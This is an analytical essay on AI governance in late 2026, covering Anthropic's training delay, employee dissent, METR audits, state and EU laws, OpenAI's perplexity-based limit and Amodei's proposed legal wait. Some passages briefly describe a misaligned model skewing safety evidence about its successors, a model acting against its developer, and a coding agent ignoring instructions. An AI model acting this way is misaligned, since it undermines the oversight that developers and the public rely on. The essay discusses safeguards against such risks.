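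Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that after training each model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve the capabilities of future models. Amodei describes this as an experiment and wants the law to require a longer wait. The delay lets staff study the model before it contributes to a more capable successor. But closely examining a model near a threshold can take about two weeks, so staff may have little time to act on a worrying result unless Anthropic extends the wait.

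The rule also exempts security, alignment and safety work, for which Anthropic may use the model as soon as it has cleared it for internal use, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. This is sensible if the new model is the best available tool for finding flaws. But Anthropic warns in its policy that a misaligned model might influence the evidence about its successors' safety, and alignment research would give it a good opportunity to do so. The wait therefore protects better against moving too fast than against sabotage.

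The Tech Trenches blogger doubts that an unaudited rule will hold, and compares it to a written instruction that their coding agent had ignored twice. Anthropic could address much of this criticism by blocking the capabilities teams' access to the new model for 14 days and logging every job that uses it. Someone would still have to judge borderline work. For example, a better way of training models to follow instructions could make them both safer and more useful.

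If Anthropic keeps up the wait, Lifland expects it to have more effect than the pretraining delay, because it would apply to each new model. In the AI Futures Project's projections, keeping the wait throughout a period of very rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland also values the wait as practice, because staff who have waited two weeks after several models will already know what to do if they have to wait two months.

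### Work for people during a pause

Anthropic's delay is a partial counterexample to Arnold's worry about idle staff. Mathur reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models), to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. They have plenty to do, because Anthropic is building restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and replacing outside software with its own. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

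These transfers are better evidence that the pause is serious than the dates are, because a company that only wanted good publicity could have left its researchers where they were. They may also reduce resistance to a longer delay, because people who work on a defence have a reason to want it finished. But most of Anthropic's work has continued, so the company has not yet tested whether it could keep its capabilities researchers through a pause of uncertain length.

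OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work when it moved research into more secure environments in August. Any developer could commit to the same priority in advance, so that researchers would know which work would resume first. Teams that wanted to avoid a long wait would then have a reason to help with safety.

### What employees told Axios

Protecting employees who object gives the decision-maker information that a manager might prefer not to pass on. Employees need to be able to object without risking their jobs or their shares in the company, and to reach someone other than the manager whose project is in question. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets any employee report concerns about how the company applies it. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised a way to report concerns anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

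*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, draws on more than two dozen sources to describe disagreements inside both companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

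OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if this hurt its own interests, and mentioned the delay to pretraining. It added that withholding a model from the public would not be enough, because "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic is right, and its point applies to the proposal some people favour to keep the most capable models inside the companies. This would prevent much misuse by outsiders, but a model could still act against its developer, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice.

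The two dozen sources are not a representative sample, since worried employees are more likely than contented ones to speak to a reporter, and some of the sources were outside the companies. The concerns still deserve weight because people inside have seen models that the public has not. Past decisions also partly support the companies' replies. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Amodei's account in Tech Trenches, Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up a significant part of its lead by doing so. But past restraint can only partly answer the employees' worries about more capable models and stronger pressure.

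It is hard to tell from their decision to speak to Axios how well dissent was protected, because they may have distrusted the internal channels or used them and lost the argument. A company could find out about staff objections through an anonymous survey before each major decision, asking those who work closely with a model whether they think it is safe to proceed. If most said no and the company went ahead anyway, its board would at least know. One commenter on the pretraining delay expected somebody to blow the whistle if it were a sham, but that is a safe assumption only if employees trust the protection they would get.

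### Whether these practices reduce errors

The best evidence that a formal pause can prevent mistakes comes from surgery. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist makes a team stop at set points to confirm, for example, that it has the right patient and procedure. A 2009 study by Haynes and colleagues found that after eight hospitals introduced the checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%. But a 2014 study by Urbach and colleagues of 101 Ontario hospitals that had adopted such checklists found no significant fall in deaths, with the rate going from 0.71% to 0.65%. Staff in Ontario may have ticked the boxes without making the checks, which is the token compliance that Arnold feared. Or the earlier study, which had no comparison group, may have overstated the benefit.

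AI developers have one piece of more direct evidence. OpenAI tested its safeguards retrospectively and concluded that the protections already in its products, which it had switched off for the original test, would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. A review that required equivalent protection during dangerous tests might therefore have prevented this failure. However, this is OpenAI's own assessment of a single incident, and it concerns a security error, which is easier to reconstruct than a mistaken judgement about a capability threshold.

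Nobody knows which threshold decisions in 2026 were wrong, so the record cannot supply an error rate. A company could estimate one for its own safety body by rehearsing with realistic case files, some with a serious flaw planted in them, such as a test run with poor tools or a filter that misses part of the traffic. If the body reviewed ten flawed files and objected to at least nine, that would be good evidence that it does more than approve what it receives, since a body that catches only half of such flaws would do that well about 1% of the time. The company would also have to include files without serious flaws, because a body that objected to everything would get a perfect score on the flawed ones. Reviewers might be more alert if they suspected a rehearsal, so the company should mix these files in with real ones and give reviewers no more time than they would have before a launch.

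## Outside evaluators, law and common limits

A company that rehearses its safety reviews still picks the reviewers and decides what to do about their objections. Outsiders can take over part of the decision by checking the company's evidence, setting legal conditions or agreeing on a limit that also binds its competitors. This helps most when commercial interests have biased the company's judgement, and less when the evidence is unclear, because an outsider reading the same ambiguous test results will be unsure too.

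### From public products to employee-like access

Most outside assessors work only with public information and public products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). They can test a model once it is on sale, but they can't check how the company tested it or whether the company left out bad results.

An evaluator with access before release can do more. In 2025 METR tested GPT-5 before its launch and had OpenAI answer an assurance checklist. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its results were not misleading. The published version left out some details of the checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, but Lucas Sato of METR said that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

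When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it could examine the company's whole argument, and it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. But Anthropic had chosen what the argument would cover. METR states in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not consider whether Anthropic was right to keep its internal tests and staff survey out of the published report.

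In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to have METR assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. OpenAI has made the same commitment, as Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei wants evaluators to go further and work permanently inside every frontier company, with much the same access as employees. An embedded evaluator can follow a decision from the start, whereas someone who tests a finished model comes in after the training run and perhaps after weeks of internal use. But evaluators who can neither delay a launch nor publish their findings still depend on the company to act on their advice.

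### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows what deep access involves, though it was separate from the embedded evaluators' work. It ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, records of its spending on AI agents, staff surveys, and forecasts for a future model. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR calling this access "unprecedented". Two Anthropic experts on the subject met METR often, collected data and commented on the analysis.

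The interviews also excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information that METR considered relevant.

METR then submitted a report of about 100 pages. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could publish its overall conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did.

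ETV Bharat reprinted Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's two reasons for redacting so much: the details were commercially sensitive, and publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The second reason is serious, because a study meant to warn about acceleration could add to it. But the redactions also spare Anthropic from outside criticism of the missing evidence, and readers can't tell whether each redaction was necessary.

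Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. They could follow the argument in the GPT-5 report without the missing passages, but the Anthropic report leaves out the strongest evidence, which researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret. Someone else who saw the same material might have reached a different conclusion about the pace of progress.

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for these assessments, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that part of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR's public criticism of the February report is some evidence against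 favouritism. Its reliance on access is a more practical concern, because a company that dislikes one report can refuse to cooperate with the next.

thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Lawmakers could then check METR's reasoning without handing the details to Anthropic's competitors, as long as they kept them secret.

### What auditors are asking for

Brundage and colleagues propose a more formal system. They define a frontier AI audit as one that verifies a developer's safety and security claims and compares its practices with relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including internal deployment and how it makes safety decisions. An audit of one model could miss that the company routinely ignores its own reviewers.

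They describe four levels of assurance:

- Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI in general.
- Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and covers more of the company.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

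Until someone works out how to reach level 4, a company determined to mislead its auditors might succeed. For now, audits are more useful for catching ordinary errors and optimism in companies that are trying to be honest.

The paper also recommends that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, an auditor might agree that a model is below a threshold when it works alone with a certain set of tools. If the company then connected it to a much better set, the finding would lapse automatically, without anyone first having to prove that the model had become dangerous.

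Company boards, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full audit report even if the public saw only a redacted version. This would answer much of the objection to METR's redactions, because somebody with power over the company would have read the redacted material.

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between a developer and its auditor. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Payment makes independence harder to maintain. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, which gives Accenture a strong reason to want the contract renewed. Several of the paper's contributors work for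 organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR, so they also have an interest in the proposal, but that doesn't make its safeguards less sensible.

### What the law requires before a release

Laws in the European Union, California and New York mainly require the developer of a frontier model to assess the risk, disclose some of what it found and report serious incidents. The developer does not need a licence to release the model.

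| Jurisdiction | The developer's main duties | What it still decides |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure it and report serious incidents | How to measure the risk and, in the first instance, whether it is acceptable |
| California | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and report to the state on risks from internal use | Its thresholds, its safeguards and whether to release |
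| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report safety incidents within 72 hours | Its thresholds, its safeguards and whether to release |

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies that signed the accompanying code of practice promise to define acceptable risk in advance and to proceed only if the model's risk meets that definition. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine developers, and it can ask them to restrict or withdraw a model.

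California can fine large developers up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks. This gives a voluntary promise some legal force, but a developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company whose model is close to a threshold could therefore lawfully move the threshold.

New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed the prohibition. An Illinois bill introduced in 2025 proposed annual third-party audits.

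Lawmakers also have to decide which developers to cover. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that rules triggered by a model's characteristics, such as its training compute, soon go out of date, and that an agency may struggle to update them. It proposes regulating large AI developers as companies instead. California uses both approaches, since its strictest duties apply to developers that exceed a compute threshold and earn more than $500 million a year. Experts advising the state called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" in a draft quoted in Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report*.

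None of these laws specifies what a developer should do when it can't rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold. If OpenAI's framework leaves that decision to company leadership, a law that requires OpenAI to follow its framework does too.

### Perplexity as a common limit

A limit that binds every developer reduces the fear that a less careful competitor will take the lead. It also prevents the most optimistic developer from deciding for everyone, the problem behind the unilateralist's curse. But setting such a limit first requires something all developers can measure. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as the measure in his post "Perplexity and Intelligence".

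Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text it hasn't seen. For each of *N* tokens, let *p* be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (sum of log *p* over all the tokens).

This is the same quantity as the loss that scaling laws predict, so a lower score is better. A model that always split its probability equally between the correct token and one other would have a perplexity of 2 and, with natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of about 0.69.

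OpenAI calculated its scores on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that appeared as the score fell. The table's middle column converts each score into the typical probability of the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

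| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 converses fluently |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 benefits from reasoning step by step |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | New abilities that OpenAI can't yet name |

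Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will go below until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of such a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. After reaching it, developers could agree on the next limit.

A limit on loss is attractive because developers can predict loss before a large training run. If small trial runs indicated that the full run would end at 0.69 and the limit was 0.70, the developer would know to meet the milestone first. Perplexity also captures improvements in algorithms, which a limit on compute would miss. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a comment quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

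Pachocki didn't name a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out. He also didn't say how to measure the milestone or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

### Why a low score is a poor measure of danger

Different companies' scores are hard to compare because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-character passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200 longer ones, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Developers could solve this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, which gives 0.2 for both. They would still need a common test text that nobody had trained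 on, and companies that specialise in code would do better on code.

A harder problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. In Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. thezvi observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

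Like any average loss, the score also doesn't show which skills have improved, and on a test set made of code it might barely change when a model gets better at biology. Nobody foresaw which abilities would appear at which score, so there is no strong reason to choose 0.70 over 0.72.

Pachocki expects small gains to matter more as models approach the best possible score, which nobody knows. A small measurement error could then hide a large advance. OpenAI's test set is also fairly small, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of its graph is an artifact of the measurement, though thezvi doubts it.

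Perplexity is therefore more promising as a signal to stop and examine a model than as proof that a model is safe or dangerous. Pachocki proposed combining it with other measurements. Developers would still need to test finished models, including after reinforcement learning, to catch the dangers that perplexity misses.

### Amodei's legal wait

On 30 November Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing (The National, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update*, 2026). The risk assessments would cover internal training and use as well as release, and government agencies or licensed third parties would do the testing. Under pacing, the authorities could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed set thresholds without a matching improvement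 in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

The speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The developer could release the model to the public during the wait. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to the plan. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

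A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a new model makes research *s* times as fast as its predecessor did. A wait of *w* days then delays the next generation by

*w* × (1 − 1/*s*).

If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 60-day wait delays progress by 30 days, a 90-day wait by 45, and Anthropic's own 14-day wait by only seven. If the new model makes research ten times as fast, the 60-day wait delays progress by 54 days. The wait therefore causes a longer delay as self-improvement speeds up, which is when people would most need time to study each model. It would have much less effect if developers could make the same progress with older models, or if they labelled capabilities research as safety work.

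Amodei's proposal takes the threshold decision partly away from the company. He had already suggested this in June, when he called for powers to block or reverse releases (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). A draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress is much more limited. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that only a federal judge in Washington, D.C., could suspend a model, at the request of the Commerce Department. The model would have to pose an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Evaluators who found such a threat would have 72 hours to report it.

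A developer that can't rule out that a threshold has been crossed would probably not meet that standard. When OpenAI warned about Astra in August, for instance, it had found a possible capability, not an imminent attack. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure and outside evaluation, whereas Amodei now wants states to remain free to set stricter rules. A rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

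### Competitors that keep going

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four frontier Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, as Freedom Bunker points out. A company that slows down alone may therefore lose its lead without slowing the field much. A federal law would also bind Google but not Chinese developers, which Amodei thinks are usually no more than six to twelve months behind. He would try to preserve that gap by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and by protecting model weights from theft.

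The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* tests this plan against a mathematical model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the advantage of winning, the cost of losing control, and doubt about whether the prize exists. Under some conditions both players pause, while under others the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. In the model, greater fear of catastrophe stops the follower from sprinting, but restricting its chips does not.

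That is a good argument for sharing evidence of danger with China. Export controls could still help, since a follower needs chips to sprint. But the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto, called Amodei's September plan an attempt to preserve American dominance, so the controls may also make China less willing to believe the warnings.

Any agreement would also need verification. The New Indian Express notes that satellites could count the missiles limited by arms-control treaties, but that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. Evaluators embedded in American companies could tell the difference, because they could see what the computers were doing. China and the United States would each have to admit such evaluators or invent another way to check.

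### Rules written by the companies they bind

Critics suspect that companies asking for regulation hope to control it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, and thought Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed their warnings. But sincere leaders could still write rules that suit their company, and Anthropic did draft a bill that would apply to itself.

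Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, says that Amodei explains at length how to align AI but never explains how to align the officials who could switch it off. An agency might block a safe model for political reasons or approve a dangerous one under pressure. Requiring the agency to publish its reasons, allow court appeals and use outside auditors would reduce this risk, though appeals would also slow urgent decisions.

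The American Conservative expects costly rules to stifle new companies and protect established ones. Audits and legal staff do cost a small company proportionally more, which is a good reason to exempt developers that are far from the frontier. A mandatory wait, by contrast, most disadvantages the company with the best model, because it gives the others time to catch up. Rules on openly published weights would be harder to design, since no agency could enforce a wait on everyone who had downloaded them.

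Others think Amodei's proposal is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first. If Casar is right that people couldn't control superintelligence, a 90-day wait would only postpone the problem unless researchers solved it in that time.

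### A presidential veto

The most immediate obstacle is President Donald Trump, who opposes binding rules and has said that "whoever wins AI wins". His administration prefers voluntary commitments, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company breaking its promises could endanger the public.

Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November 2026, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join every Democrat.

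Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports, have better prospects because they might attract enough Republican votes to override a veto. Congress could also require companies to secure their model weights against theft by China before they train more powerful models. This requirement would apply even if nobody had proved that the new model would cross a capability threshold.
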